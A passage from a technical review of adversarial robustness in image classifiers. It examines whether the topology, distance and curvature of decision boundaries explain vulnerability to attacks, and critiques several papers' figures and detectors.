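| Moons, 10% noise | 19.19 | 20.00 | 19.70 |
| Moons, 20% noise | 19.40 | 19.50 | 19.40 |
| SPECT heart scans (267, 22) | 16.38 | 18.31 | 17.54 |
| Congress votes (435, 16) | 4.13 | 4.12 | 4.58 |
| Molecular biology (106, 57) | 16.32 | 19.10 | 12.62 |
| Cancer (286, 9) | 28.64 | 29.00 | 28.31 |
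| Vertebral (310, 6) | 13.56 | 12.56 | 12.24 |
| Energy (768, 8) | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Kidney cancer proteins (243, 166) | 28.87 | 31.38 | 26.81 |
| Brain imaging (1,092, 19) | 31.32 | 34.07 | 33.24 |

The penalty lowered the error of kernel logistic regression on eleven of the fourteen datasets, left it unchanged on two and raised it on one. Most of the gains are small. With 10% label noise, the error fell by 0.3 percentage points, or three of the 1,000 data points, and Chen and colleagues report no standard deviations.

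They claim that their method has a bigger advantage on noisy data, and support this by plotting its error alongside those of the two geometric methods. At 20% label noise, the geometric methods have errors of 30.6% and 30.2%, compared with 19.4% for the topological penalty. But kernel logistic regression without the penalty has an error of 19.5%, so nearly all of the resistance to label noise comes from the underlying model.

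Two of the paper's printed averages also overstate the benefit. The paper gives kernel logistic regression an average error of 21.63% on the six synthetic datasets, but the rows in its table average 17.16%, which cuts the gain from 4.7 points to 0.2. For the six datasets from the public UCI repository, it gives an average error of 11.80% with the penalty, but the rows average 12.64%, which cuts the gain from 2.1 points to 1.3. Most of the remaining 1.3 points comes from the molecular biology data, where the penalised model classified about seven more of the 106 examples correctly.

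### From height to distance

A change to f and a change to the input are different things, but a limit on the slope of f connects them. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y. If y is on the boundary, f(y) = 0, so |f(x)| ≤ L‖x − y‖. This holds for every boundary point, including the nearest one, and therefore

boundary distance of x ≥ |f(x)| / L.

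Every input within h/L of a pocket's peak therefore gets the same label, where h is the height of the peak. For a given L, a tall pocket must be wide, though a shallow pocket can be wide too.

This inequality doesn't include the number of pieces, and two changes to the example with two bumps show why that number can't replace height and slope. Squeezing the function sideways by a factor of ten, to f(10x), keeps its three boundary points and all its heights but reduces every boundary distance to a tenth. The constant L rises from 1 to 10, so the ratio of height to L also falls to a tenth. Dividing f by ten instead leaves the boundary and all the distances unchanged. Every height falls to a tenth and L falls to 0.1, so their ratio is unchanged too.

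Without L, height thus only partly measures distance, and the penalty does not include L. Dividing the weights of the kernel model by ten leaves its boundary unchanged but cuts the penalty roughly a hundredfold. The ordinary loss discourages this shrinking because it favours confident correct scores, but training can still reduce the penalty this way. In *Topological Regularization via Persistence-Sensitive Optimization* (2020), Nigmetov, Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained a five-layer neural network and then ran 30 steps on a similar loss, meant to remove only the small features of the network's function. The steps pushed the whole function towards a constant, shrinking the large features as well.

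Removing a piece of the boundary can move the boundary away from some inputs or closer to others. In the example, lowering the tiny bump below zero raises the boundary distance of x = 2 from 0.2 to 1. This is the most plausible way for the penalty to make a classifier more robust, because a mislabelled training example creates a pocket, and deleting the pocket protects its correctly labelled neighbours. But in the landscape with the basin 0.55 deep, opening a channel through the pass is a smaller change than removing the basin, and it also reduces the number of pieces by one. Inputs at the pass, which were at least 0.21/L from the boundary, now lie in the channel and have the other label. Inputs on either side of the channel are now next to a boundary, and the basin is still there.

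According to Chen and colleagues, their penalty has the advantage of simplifying the boundary without smoothing the whole classifier. This may be a drawback for robustness, because smoothing lowers L. In their kernel model with a Gaussian kernel of width σ, L is at most about 0.15 S/σ, where S is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If the penalty lets cross-validation choose a narrower kernel without overfitting, the distance guaranteed for a given score shrinks in proportion to σ, unless the weights also shrink.

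### Was the result ever attacked?

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of adversarial robustness after training with this penalty. The closest follow-up is by Nigmetov and colleagues, who replaced the penalty to avoid the flattening. They remove the function's small features to make a simplified copy, then train the network towards that copy at every vertex instead of only at critical points. On three clusters of 1,000 points with 20% of the labels shuffled, this cut the validation loss of an overfitted network by more than 20%. On seven UCI classification datasets, it averaged 87.0% accuracy, compared with 86.1% for an ordinary penalty on the squared weights and 84.9% for no penalty. They report the best setting found for each method, and the topological method had between 240 and 360 combinations of settings to try on each dataset, which may inflate its accuracy.

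Their method also adds unlabelled points at random positions around each training example, so the graph can contain pockets that the training examples miss. This makes it more likely than the original to improve robustness, but a few random points in a high-dimensional space will rarely land in a pocket that an attacker could find by following the gradient. They did not test their networks against attacks either.

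Later papers describe the 2019 result in terms of accuracy. Carrière and colleagues present the penalty as a way to limit overfitting, and Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Topo-ADV*, a paper about attacks on three-dimensional shapes, credit it with better generalization and stability. *A Topology Layer for Machine Learning* (2019) already mentions speculation that models relying on topological features might resist adversarial attacks. Researchers have since tested topological defences, but these use the topology of something other than the decision boundary. Arafat et al. (2025), in *When Witnesses Defend*, report that graph neural networks resist attacks better when trained with a loss based on the topology of the input graph. *TopoReformer* (2025) matches the topology of the input data to that of a compressed representation. Neither result shows whether a boundary with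 fewer pieces is harder to attack.

A direct test would train the same model with and without the penalty and compare boundary distances among models of equal accuracy. It would also have to control for geometry, because a shorter boundary could explain both fewer pieces and larger boundary distances. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) relates adversarial training to a penalty on the boundary's perimeter, and such a penalty also removes small pockets, since each adds perimeter while enclosing little volume. Bell and Glickenstein (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, raised robustness with a training term that aligns the classifier's gradients with the surface near which the data lie. Their "persistence" is the stability of a label under random sampling around an input, and their training term involves no homology.

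## Image classifiers with connected regions that are still easy to attack

A penalty on small pieces of the decision boundary can only help a classifier whose boundary has them. Several groups have tested whether adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets of the wrong label by trying to draw a path from one image to another without changing the label on the way. Such paths are easy to find, even when one of the images is adversarial.

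### Paths between images that share a label

Two inputs lie in the same piece of a decision region if a continuous path joins them and the label stays the same all along it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, introduced an algorithm that searches for such a path. They published the final version a year later as *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018). The algorithm works as follows:

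1. Take the midpoint between the two images. If the network gives it a different label, move it by the smallest change that restores the wanted label.
2. Join the midpoint to both images with straight segments, and check the label at closely spaced points along them. The spacing is one ten-thousandth of the distance between the original images.
3. If any of these points has the wrong label, repeat the procedure on each segment.

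Fawzi and colleagues mainly tested CaffeNet, a network trained on the photographs of ImageNet. Each path ran from an ordinary validation image to another validation image with the same predicted label, an image of something else that an attack had changed so that the network gave it that label, or random noise changed in the same way. They tried 1,000 pairs of each kind and found a path every time. GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 gave similar results.

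The pairs that include an adversarial image are the best test for isolated pockets. If an adversarial "puma" sat in an isolated pocket, no path could join it to a real puma without leaving the region classified as puma. If these 1,000 images were a random sample, then at 95% confidence no more than about 0.3% of such images lie in separate pieces. In 2017 the group wrote that a continuous path "always exists", but in 2018 they wrote that the evidence "hints" at one. They added that the boundary could cross a path between two neighbouring sample points, so the method gives no formal certificate.

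The paths had ten anchor points on average and were only 1.0001 times as long as the straight line. A path with one bend in the middle has this length if its midpoint is off the straight line by 0.7% of the distance between the two images. The regions are still not convex. A random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not.

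In one example, the straight line between two images with the same label crossed the regions of four other labels. Along that line, the region containing the two images is in at least two pieces, although a slightly bent path joins them. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) estimates a count of connected regions in low-dimensional subsets of the input space and reports that it correlates with the gap between training and test performance. Such a count can be high even when every region is connected in the full space, so it is not an estimate of β0.

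*On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* (2023) reports a similar experiment with a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. For most pairs of images, the straight line between them stayed within one label. In examples where the line crossed other labels, a few steps of optimisation produced a curved path that avoided them.

### Fragility makes paths easy to find

Step 1 of the path-finding algorithm is an adversarial attack, because it looks for the smallest change that gives an input a chosen label. The chosen label is never far away, which keeps the detours short but also makes the network fragile. The paths found by Fawzi and colleagues may therefore be partly a product of this vulnerability, and it is unclear whether robust networks have connected regions too.

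Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, present an algorithm that starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves it towards a target image, such as a terrier. At each step it removes the part of the movement that would change the network's confidence in "goose", then adds a small correction that raises the confidence again. The result looks like the terrier, but the network still labels it a goose. They ran the algorithm on about 1,000 ImageNet images with five targets each, using ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and then measured the confidence in the source label along the straight line from each source to its result.

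| Network | Root-mean-square difference from the target | Largest difference at any pixel | Average confidence along the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.93 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.94 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.73 |

The last figure is close to that network's average confidence on the source images, 0.76. In all four networks, a straight path of images classified as "goose" runs from a real goose to an image close to a terrier. Adversarial training changed how close the path comes to the terrier. For ResNet-50, the root-mean-square figures correspond to Euclidean distances of about 3 and 11. The path exists with and without adversarial training, so its existence can't explain why one network is more robust than the other.

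The paths from real images to standard adversarial examples are less direct. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the median confidence falls to nearly zero in the middle of the straight line between a real image and an adversarial image with the same label. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues, 2024) tested GoogLeNet on 5,000 pairs of real images and 5,000 mixed pairs of one real and one adversarial image. The median of the lowest probability along the line, converted from the paper's loss values, was about 17% for the real pairs and 0.25% for the mixed pairs. Bent paths could still join the adversarial images to real ones while keeping the probability of the label above 99.9%, but they needed more bends than paths between two real images.

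Vrabel and colleagues used this difference to build a detector that measures the height of the loss barrier along the straight line from an input to a reference image. On CIFAR-10, it classified 93.7% of inputs correctly under the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 86.8% for the best earlier method. Under the simpler fast gradient sign attack, it classified only 69.8% correctly, compared with 99.6% for the best method. None of the five attacks tested was designed to evade the detector. A purely topological test would have found no difference between real and adversarial images, since they lie in the same connected region.

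Regions may be connected even without training. Vrabel and colleagues also joined two synthetic inputs in an untrained ResNet-18 using four straight segments. They suggest an explanation from percolation theory, which studies when randomly filled cells link up. Suppose we divide the input space into small cubes and give each one of ten equally likely labels at random. With 3,072 coordinates, a cube shares faces with 6,144 others. About 614 of these neighbours have its label, so cubes with the same label almost always form one large cluster. Real networks give nearby inputs similar outputs, so the labels are not independent. Vrabel and colleagues therefore offer the result as a conjecture, though they expect the correlation to make regions more connected.

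### Filling a loop with a surface

A connected region can still have a hole that a loop winds around, even in high dimension. For example, removing a flat subspace with two dimensions fewer than the whole space leaves a connected region, but a loop around the missing subspace cannot shrink to a point within that region. Arjhun Swaminathan and Mete Akgün tested for such holes in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*.

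They take four images with the same predicted label and join them in a loop, using the path-finding method of Fawzi and colleagues. They then try to fill the loop with a surface on which the label never changes, starting with a single patch that blends the four images. If any point in a grid of samples on the patch has a wrong label, they split the patch into four and move any new corner with a wrong label back into the region by a small targeted change. A patch passes if all its sample points have the right label, or if its corners do and it is smaller than half a grey level per pixel in root-mean-square terms. A loop counts as filled only if every patch passes within 14 rounds of splitting.

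The ImageNet tests used one loop for each of 1,000 labels in each of six classifiers, which included convolutional networks and transformers. All 6,000 loops could be filled with a surface, which needed an average of 4,462 patches for the transformer Swin-T and 24,248 for DenseNet-121. The next experiment compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

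| Network | Loops tested | Loops filled | Median number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, first run | 1,000 | 1,000 | 7,960 |
| Trained, second run | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,482 |
| Untrained, first run | 770 | 394 | 64,564 |
| Untrained, second run | 750 | 483 | 60,690 |

One untrained network gave all 10,000 test images the same label, so Swaminathan and Akgün adjusted the untrained networks by subtracting each label's average score before picking the highest. They then filled 877 of the 1,520 loops in these networks. They ran out of rounds on the other 643, which does not prove that a hole was in the way. The comparison with trained networks suggests that training makes regions easier to fill, but it does not isolate the effect of training because the adjustment also changes the classifier.

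Filling every loop is informative only if the method would leave a loop unfilled when it surrounds a hole. To test this, Swaminathan and Akgün built a region with a known hole, a ring in two coordinates extended across 3,070 others. When the hole's radius was at least half a grey level, the method correctly left a loop around it unfilled. When the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less, the method wrongly counted the loop as filled. A second loop that did not go around the hole was always easy to fill.

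These sizes are small to a person but may be large enough for an attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by half a grey level moves a CIFAR image a Euclidean distance of about 0.11 and an ImageNet image about 0.76. An adversarial change spread thinly over all the pixels can be this small, so the method may miss holes at the scale of these attacks.

These experiments have other limits. The ImageNet loops were built from the first four suitable images for each label, so they are not a random sample. The points on a surface need not look like photographs, or even have valid pixel values. Labels can also change between sample points, and when Swaminathan and Akgün checked two finished surfaces more finely, they found six wrong labels among 8,450 points. At resolutions other than the default, 13 of 588 attempts ended because the repair step failed.

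As with the paths, the repairs were tiny. In three surfaces examined in detail, the largest corner shift was about a twentieth of a grey level. A small change was almost always enough to reach the right label, which makes loops easy to fill but also makes the classifiers easy to attack. The experiments did not compare fragile classifiers with robust ones, so it remains unknown whether loops would be as easy to fill in a robust network.

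### What connected regions imply for the boundary

The relation between regions and their boundary, given at the start, lets us restate these findings in terms of boundary homology. Suppose a classifier has two labels, each region is connected, and every loop in each region can be filled. Then the boundary has β0 = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and β1 = 0 + 0 = 0, the same as a flat boundary. If most trained image classifiers are like this, these two Betti numbers can't predict which networks are fragile and which are robust.

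With many labels the conclusion is weaker. Let A be the region labelled "goose" and B everything else. If A is connected and has no loops, its boundary has exactly as many pieces and loops as B. Each label was tested separately, without examining how the other 999 regions fit together. But if all the regions are connected, each of the other regions must lie entirely inside one piece of B, so a pocket enclosed by A must contain the whole region of at least one other label.

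The loop experiments don't test for holes of higher dimension. Filling loops can't detect a small ball of "cat" inside the "goose" region, because paths and surfaces can go around it. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 coordinates, that ball creates a hole of dimension 150,527 in the "goose" region. A path-finder could detect it by starting inside the ball and failing to reach an ordinary cat, but someone would first have to find an input there.

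### A spike and an island

The evidence so far is that attacks succeed on classifiers whose topology looks simple. This is possible because boundary distances and Betti numbers can change independently, as they did for the ring. Two further constructions show how independent they can be.

Let the boundary in the plane be the line x₁ = 1, with label A to its left, and put a data point at the origin. Its boundary distance is 1. Now replace the line with the curve

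x₁ = 1 − 0.99 · max(0, 1 − |x₂|/0.001).

The curve is the same line except for a spike of label B, 0.002 wide at its base, whose tip reaches (0.01, 0). The spike reduces the data point's distance to the boundary from 1 to 0.01. It doesn't change the Betti numbers of the boundary or of either region, because sliding each point to the right by 0.99 · max(0, 1 − |x₂|/0.001) straightens the boundary, and this map is continuous with a continuous inverse. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of five units computes this classifier exactly.

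The spike barely affects ordinary accuracy because its area is about 0.001. A step of length 0.5 in a random direction from the data point lands in the spike about once in 3,200 tries, but an attacker who knows the direction succeeds every time with a step just over 0.01 long. Any number of data points at different heights x₂ can each have a spike, and the boundary is still a single curve without loops.

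The opposite case keeps the straight line and adds a disc of label B with radius 0.001 centred at (−100, 0). The boundary now has β0 = 2 and β1 = 1 instead of 1 and 0. Every data point within 10 of the origin is still closer to the line than to the disc, so its distance to the boundary doesn't change. A thousand such discs would raise β0 to 1,001 without making any of these points easier to attack.

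Persistent homology ranks the two cases in the wrong order. If we sample the boundary densely and thicken the samples, the island appears as a separate piece that survives until a scale of about 101, which makes it the most prominent feature in the diagram. The spike adds no feature, because its two sides merge from the tip towards the base and never enclose a hole.

Both shapes are artificial, and topology could still be linked to vulnerability in particular architectures. The best argument for such a link concerns overly narrow networks.

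### Narrow networks and forced bridges

If a class truly consists of separate pieces but a network can only produce connected regions, the network has to join the pieces with a bridge, and it mislabels the inputs on that bridge. Like the slit across the ring, such a bridge would be an error caused by a limit on topology.

Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, prove that some networks are limited in this way. Every decision region of a feedforward network is connected if

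1. the first hidden layer is no wider than the input, and no later hidden layer is wider than the one before it,
2. the activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value, and
3. the weight matrices of the hidden layers have full rank.

The proof works backwards from the output. In the last hidden layer, the points that receive a given label satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so they form a convex set, which is connected. Undoing the activation function keeps the set connected because the function's inverse is continuous. Undoing a full-rank linear map that doesn't increase the number of coordinates also keeps it connected, because the inputs that map to each output form a flat subspace that varies continuously with the output. Repeating these steps for every layer gives a connected region in the input space.

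Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, satisfies condition 2. Ordinary ReLU and the sigmoid do not. For networks with one hidden layer, however, the proof does not require the function to take every real value, so it also covers the sigmoid. Nguyen and colleagues give counterexamples with disconnected regions when the layers widen again, when a weight matrix lacks full rank, and when the activation is ReLU. One hidden unit more than the number of inputs is enough to allow disconnected regions. In a two-dimensional test, a network with two hidden units learned a roughly straight boundary, while a network with three learned separate regions.

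They then looked for bridges in images. They took one handwritten 1 from MNIST and rotated it. Images turned by up to 5° in either direction formed the red class, and images turned by 15° to 20° in either direction formed the blue class, which therefore had two separate pieces. A network with 784 hidden units, as many as the input has pixels, learned the training data perfectly. By the theorem, its blue region had to be connected. To find a bridge, they changed a red image slightly so that the network labelled it blue, and drew straight lines from it to a blue image on each side. The network labelled all 10,000 points they checked on each line blue with high confidence, although many looked like red images. A network with 200 hidden units, trained on all ten digits, had a similar path between two 5s that passed through an altered 4.

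These experiments illustrate the theorem well, but they don't show that narrowness caused the problem. Nguyen and colleagues describe the image test only for networks narrow enough for the theorem to apply, and Fawzi and colleagues found the same kind of path, through the same kind of altered image, in networks too wide for it to apply. Testing a wider network, which could keep the two blue pieces apart, would show whether the extra width removes the bridge.

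The theorem also leaves open where the bridge goes. Nguyen and colleagues use a plane example in which the blue class fills two blocks, one with x₁ between −2 and −1 and one with x₁ between 1 and 2, and the red class fills the gap between them. In both classes x₂ lies between −½ and ½. Consider a network with two leaky ReLU units σ, with slope 0.1 for negative inputs, that outputs blue when

σ(x₁ − 1 + 0.0001x₂) + σ(−x₁ − 1 + 0.0001x₂) > −0.198.

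This network meets all the theorem's conditions, so its blue region is connected. Near the data, its boundaries are at x₁ ≈ −1.002 and x₁ ≈ 1.002, almost exactly where they should be. The two blue sides meet only where x₂ is above 100, so the bridge between them is too far from the red points to make any of them easier to attack. The theorem doesn't determine whether a bridge passes close to real inputs, which is a question of geometry.

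### When one class surrounds another

The topological argument is stronger when the bridge has no other possible route. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) proves a related result that also covers ReLU. If no layer is wider than the input, and the activation is ReLU or any continuous, strictly monotonic function, every piece of every decision region extends to infinity. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (2020) derives this another way for ReLU networks and adds an architecture-based limit on having several bounded pieces. A narrow ReLU network can therefore have disconnected regions, but not an island like the one constructed above.

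Beise and colleagues tested their result on two concentric spheres, one for each class. Their result implies that the region containing the inner sphere must extend to infinity, so it must cross the outer sphere somewhere and mislabel the points there. They trained ReLU networks with 2, 3, 8 or 20 inputs and one, two or ten hidden layers, repeating each setting 100 times. No network whose layers were as wide as the input reached 100% test accuracy. Networks with one more unit per layer sometimes did, though some settings with 8 and 20 inputs never did.

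Like the slit, the breach can be very narrow and still leave the points beside it easy to attack. In high dimension, though, very few points lie beside a narrow breach. On a circle of radius 1, about 3% of the points lie within 0.1 of any given point. On a sphere of radius 1 in a space with 20 coordinates, the share is about 10⁻²⁰. So if a narrow network makes many points on a high-dimensional sphere vulnerable, its breach must be far larger than the topology requires.

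These theorems don't cover most modern image classifiers. The first layer of ResNet-50 has about 803,000 units for an input of 150,528 numbers, and the first layer of the CIFAR-100 network that Swaminathan and Akgün trained has 65,536 units for 3,072 numbers. The theorems don't rule out disconnected regions or isolated pockets in these networks, but the experiments found none. The connected regions must have some other cause, such as high dimension or the way training works.

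Small fully connected networks are often narrow enough for the limit to apply, but it seems to have little effect on them. Beise and colleagues trained networks much narrower than the input on MNIST, FashionMNIST and a set of handwritten letters, and reached 100% accuracy on the training data. They suggest that the limit might become relevant if it depended on the dimension of the surface the data lie near instead of the number of pixels, but leave the question open. That dimension is presumably much smaller than the number of pixels, so any such limit would affect only very narrow networks.

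### Bridges inside a defence

A similar argument applies to some defences against adversarial examples, and here the researchers did change the topology. These defences use a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into realistic data. Before classifying an input, they replace it with the nearest point that the model can generate, in an attempt to undo the attack. In *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) point out that a continuous model can't split a connected source of random numbers into separate pieces. If the source is a single bell-shaped cloud and the data form two separate pieces, the model must also generate points in the gap between them. They prove that this happens whenever the source has fewer clouds than the data have pieces. The defence can then replace an attacked input with a point from the gap,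 which belongs to neither class.

They tested this on three two-dimensional datasets (two crescents, three spirals and two circles) by moving points 0.2 away from the data and measuring how far from their original positions the defence left them. With one cloud too few, the average errors were 0.65, 1.52 and 0.70. With one cloud per class, they were 0.15, 0.44 and 0.18, which is 23% to 29% as large.

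This is the clearest case in which correcting a topological mistake improved a defence, but the improved model differed in other ways too. It also learned from the class labels, and its search for the nearest point started separately on each piece of the data, which avoids getting stuck on the wrong piece. Jang and colleagues list a bad starting point as a separate cause of failure, so the average errors do not show how much of the gain came from the number of pieces. The corrected topology was that of the generated data, so the result also does not show that changing the number of pieces in a classifier's boundary would make the classifier more robust.

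## Distance, curvature and volume of the boundary

The spike and the island show that an image's distance to the boundary can change independently of the boundary's homology, but both are artificial shapes. Several groups have measured how close the boundaries of trained networks come to images, how they bend and how much space they fill. Their results support the rival view that the geometry of the boundary makes a network fragile, whatever the boundary's Betti numbers.

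### Close in many directions

Paiton and colleagues looked for all the short paths from an image out of its decision region. For each image, their optimiser finds the smallest change that produces a wrong label, then the smallest such change at right angles to the first, then the smallest at right angles to both, and so on. Every changed image must still have valid pixel values. They searched from 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and stopped after 50 directions. They mainly compared two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial examples with perturbations of length up to 0.5.

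The table shows how many of the 100 images had a wrongly labelled point within a given Euclidean distance. Paiton and colleagues report accuracies, and dividing these by each network's accuracy on unchanged images (95.25% and 90.83%) gives the counts.

| Distance | Ordinary, nearest direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, nearest | Adversarially trained, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
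| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, 89 images had ten perpendicular directions that all led to a wrong label within 0.25. A thin spike in the boundary would give an image only one such direction, so spikes are a poor model of this network. Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the ideas that adversarial examples are isolated and that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them.

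The number of directions also shows that the boundary bends. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong labels. If the boundary with each wrong label were flat, an exact search without pixel limits would end after nine directions, because each step would use up the only direction that leads towards one of those boundaries. The search found 50 directions for every image. Pixel limits and an imperfect optimiser could add a few directions, but these would mostly lead to much more distant points, whereas the measured distances grew slowly and smoothly.

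To see what happens between these directions, Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random directions within the space that they span. The boundary was usually close there too. This evidence is weaker because they excluded every direction in which the boundary lay beyond the valid pixel range. These exclusions removed up to 60% of the samples for the ordinary network, probably including many of the longest distances.

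They describe their results on MNIST as largely consistent, but the tables show a big difference. In an ordinary network, a wrong label lies within a distance of 2 of about 98% of the digits, and within 0.25 of about the same share of CIFAR-10 images. Within those distances, only about 5% of the digits have ten perpendicular directions that lead to a wrong label, compared with 89% of the CIFAR-10 images.

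Adversarial training changed these distances far more than architecture did. The larger WideResNet-70-16 had almost the same distances as ResNet-50 when both were trained normally, and somewhat longer ones when both were trained adversarially. Both are residual networks, so the comparison covers only a narrow range of designs. Adversarial training also changed which wrong labels lie nearby. The entropy of these labels, which is higher when they are more varied, rose for eight of ten classes in ResNet-50 and six in WideResNet-70-16.

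### Which way the boundary bends

The curvature of a circle of radius r is 1/r, so a tight bend has high curvature and a straight line has none. A surface in n dimensions has n − 1 principal curvatures at each point, one for each of n − 1 perpendicular directions along the surface. In the convention used here, curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the image and negative where it bends away.

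In their 2017 preprint, Fawzi and colleagues measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundary at the point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN. Most of the curvatures were close to zero, so the boundary was almost flat in most directions. Of the rest, more were negative than positive.

The strongly curved directions were partly the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues estimated 200 shared directions from 100 training images. The boundary was also unusually curved along the leading directions near images they had not used. Noise confined to the 200 directions changed LeNet's labels much more often than noise that avoided them. They also measured what fraction of the length of various changes lay within the shared directions.

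| Change to the image | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The figure for random noise matches chance, since √(200/3,072) ≈ 0.25. Squaring the fractions shows that the shared directions, 6.5% of the total, contain 41% of an adversarial perturbation's squared length in LeNet and 36% in NiN, so more than half lies outside them. The difference between two images is mostly outside the shared directions, which helps to explain why straight paths between images with the same label rarely leave their region.

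The shortest adversarial perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, while principal directions run along the boundary, so the two are perpendicular at any one boundary point. The overlap between them therefore shows that the directions in which the boundary bends near some images are often the directions that lead to it from others.

Paiton and colleagues found the same negative tendency near images in ordinary networks, and found more curvature within their adversarial directions than within random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter. They used networks with smooth activation functions because the score of a ReLU network is piecewise linear and has no useful second derivatives.

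They also argue that earlier papers used incorrect formulas for curvature. If F is the difference between two scores, the curvature of the boundary F = 0 in a direction tangent to it is the second derivative of F in that direction divided by the length of F's gradient. For example, if F = x₁² + x₂² − 100, the boundary is a circle of radius 10. The second derivative is 2 and the gradient has length 20, so the curvature is 0.1, the correct value for a circle of that radius. The calculation must leave out the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which earlier authors did by projecting that direction away.

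Paiton and colleagues tested two such formulas on spheres. One, from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, who co-wrote the 2017 preprint, had an average error of about 150,000 on a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, where every curvature is 0.1. As printed, the formula does not scale the gradient to length 1, so it isn't a projection. The 2017 preprint gives the same expression but calls it a projection, so the mistake may be only in the text. Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier measurements may have been correct.

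Their objection to the other formula, from Poole and colleagues (2016), seems to be mistaken. That formula does scale the gradient, and in all nine tests its average error is exactly 1/(nr) for a sphere of radius r in n dimensions, as it would be if n − 1 of its values were exactly right and the other were zero. That zero should be discarded because it belongs to the direction perpendicular to the surface, which has no principal curvature. Fawzi and colleagues kept only the nonzero values, so if their code scaled the gradient, the correction does not change their findings.

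It is harder to tell whether curvature causes vulnerability. A flat boundary can lie very close to an image, as in the toy example at the start of the report. Adversarial training both moves the boundary away and flattens it, so comparing it with standard training cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

### Detecting attacks from curvature

A small adversarial perturbation carries an image just across the boundary. If the boundary bends away from the original image, it bends around the perturbed one, so the sign of the average curvature reverses. Fawzi and colleagues turned this reversal into a detector:

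1. For each label other than the predicted one, take the difference between its score and the predicted label's score.
2. Estimate the average curvature of this difference along random directions, measured at the image itself to avoid searching for the boundary.
3. Average the results over all the labels, and classify the image as adversarial if the average exceeds a threshold.
4. If the image is adversarial, return the label with the highest curvature as the probable original.

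On CIFAR-10, the sign of the average curvature at the boundary correctly identified 97% of original images and 96% of perturbed images for LeNet, and 94% and 93% for NiN. The table that reports these figures reverses the signs given in the text. On ImageNet, the detector was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet at the best threshold. With a threshold of zero, it recovered the original labels of 92% of perturbed images for GoogLeNet, 88% for CaffeNet and 74% for VGG-19.

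The perturbations came from DeepFool, an attack that makes very small changes. When Fawzi and colleagues multiplied them by 2 or 5, detection became less accurate because the image moved away from the part of the boundary that the detector measures. An attacker could therefore weaken the detector by making a larger change. Fawzi and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack, which could search directly for a wrongly labelled input with negative average curvature. Flattening the boundary through adversarial training would probably also weaken the signal, though nobody seems to have tested this.

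### Why noise undoes an attack

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues studied the same asymmetry by adding random noise. They define the persistence of an input as the largest σ for which Gaussian noise with any standard deviation up to σ leaves the label unchanged at least 70% of the time. This measure is unrelated to persistent homology.

If an input lies at distance r from a flat boundary, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ keeps its label with probability Φ(r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this probability to 0.7 gives a persistence of about 1.9r on both sides of the boundary. If the boundary is curved, persistence differs between the two sides. High dimension amplifies this difference because noise moves the input in every direction along the boundary, and the effects of curvature in these directions add up. In n dimensions, an average curvature of κ shifts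 the boundary relative to the input by about ½(n − 1)κσ².

For CIFAR-10 images, n = 3,072. If the average curvature has size 0.01, like that of a sphere of radius 100, and σ = 0.1, the shift is about 0.15. Now take two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary, each 0.05 away from it. If the boundary were flat, each would keep its label under noise 69% of the time. With the curvature, the input on the side the boundary bends away from keeps its label 98% of the time, and the other only 15%. Curvature that is very small in each direction can therefore make adversarial labels very unstable.

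The table shows some of the measured averages. The scales differ between networks, so comparisons are meaningful only within a row.

| Network | Test data | Persistence of natural images | Persistence of adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer, strongest regularization | MNIST | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | MNIST | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 2 channels | MNIST | 3.33 | 0.027 |
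| Convolutional, 512 channels | MNIST | 0.793 | 0.0929 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet goldfinches | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
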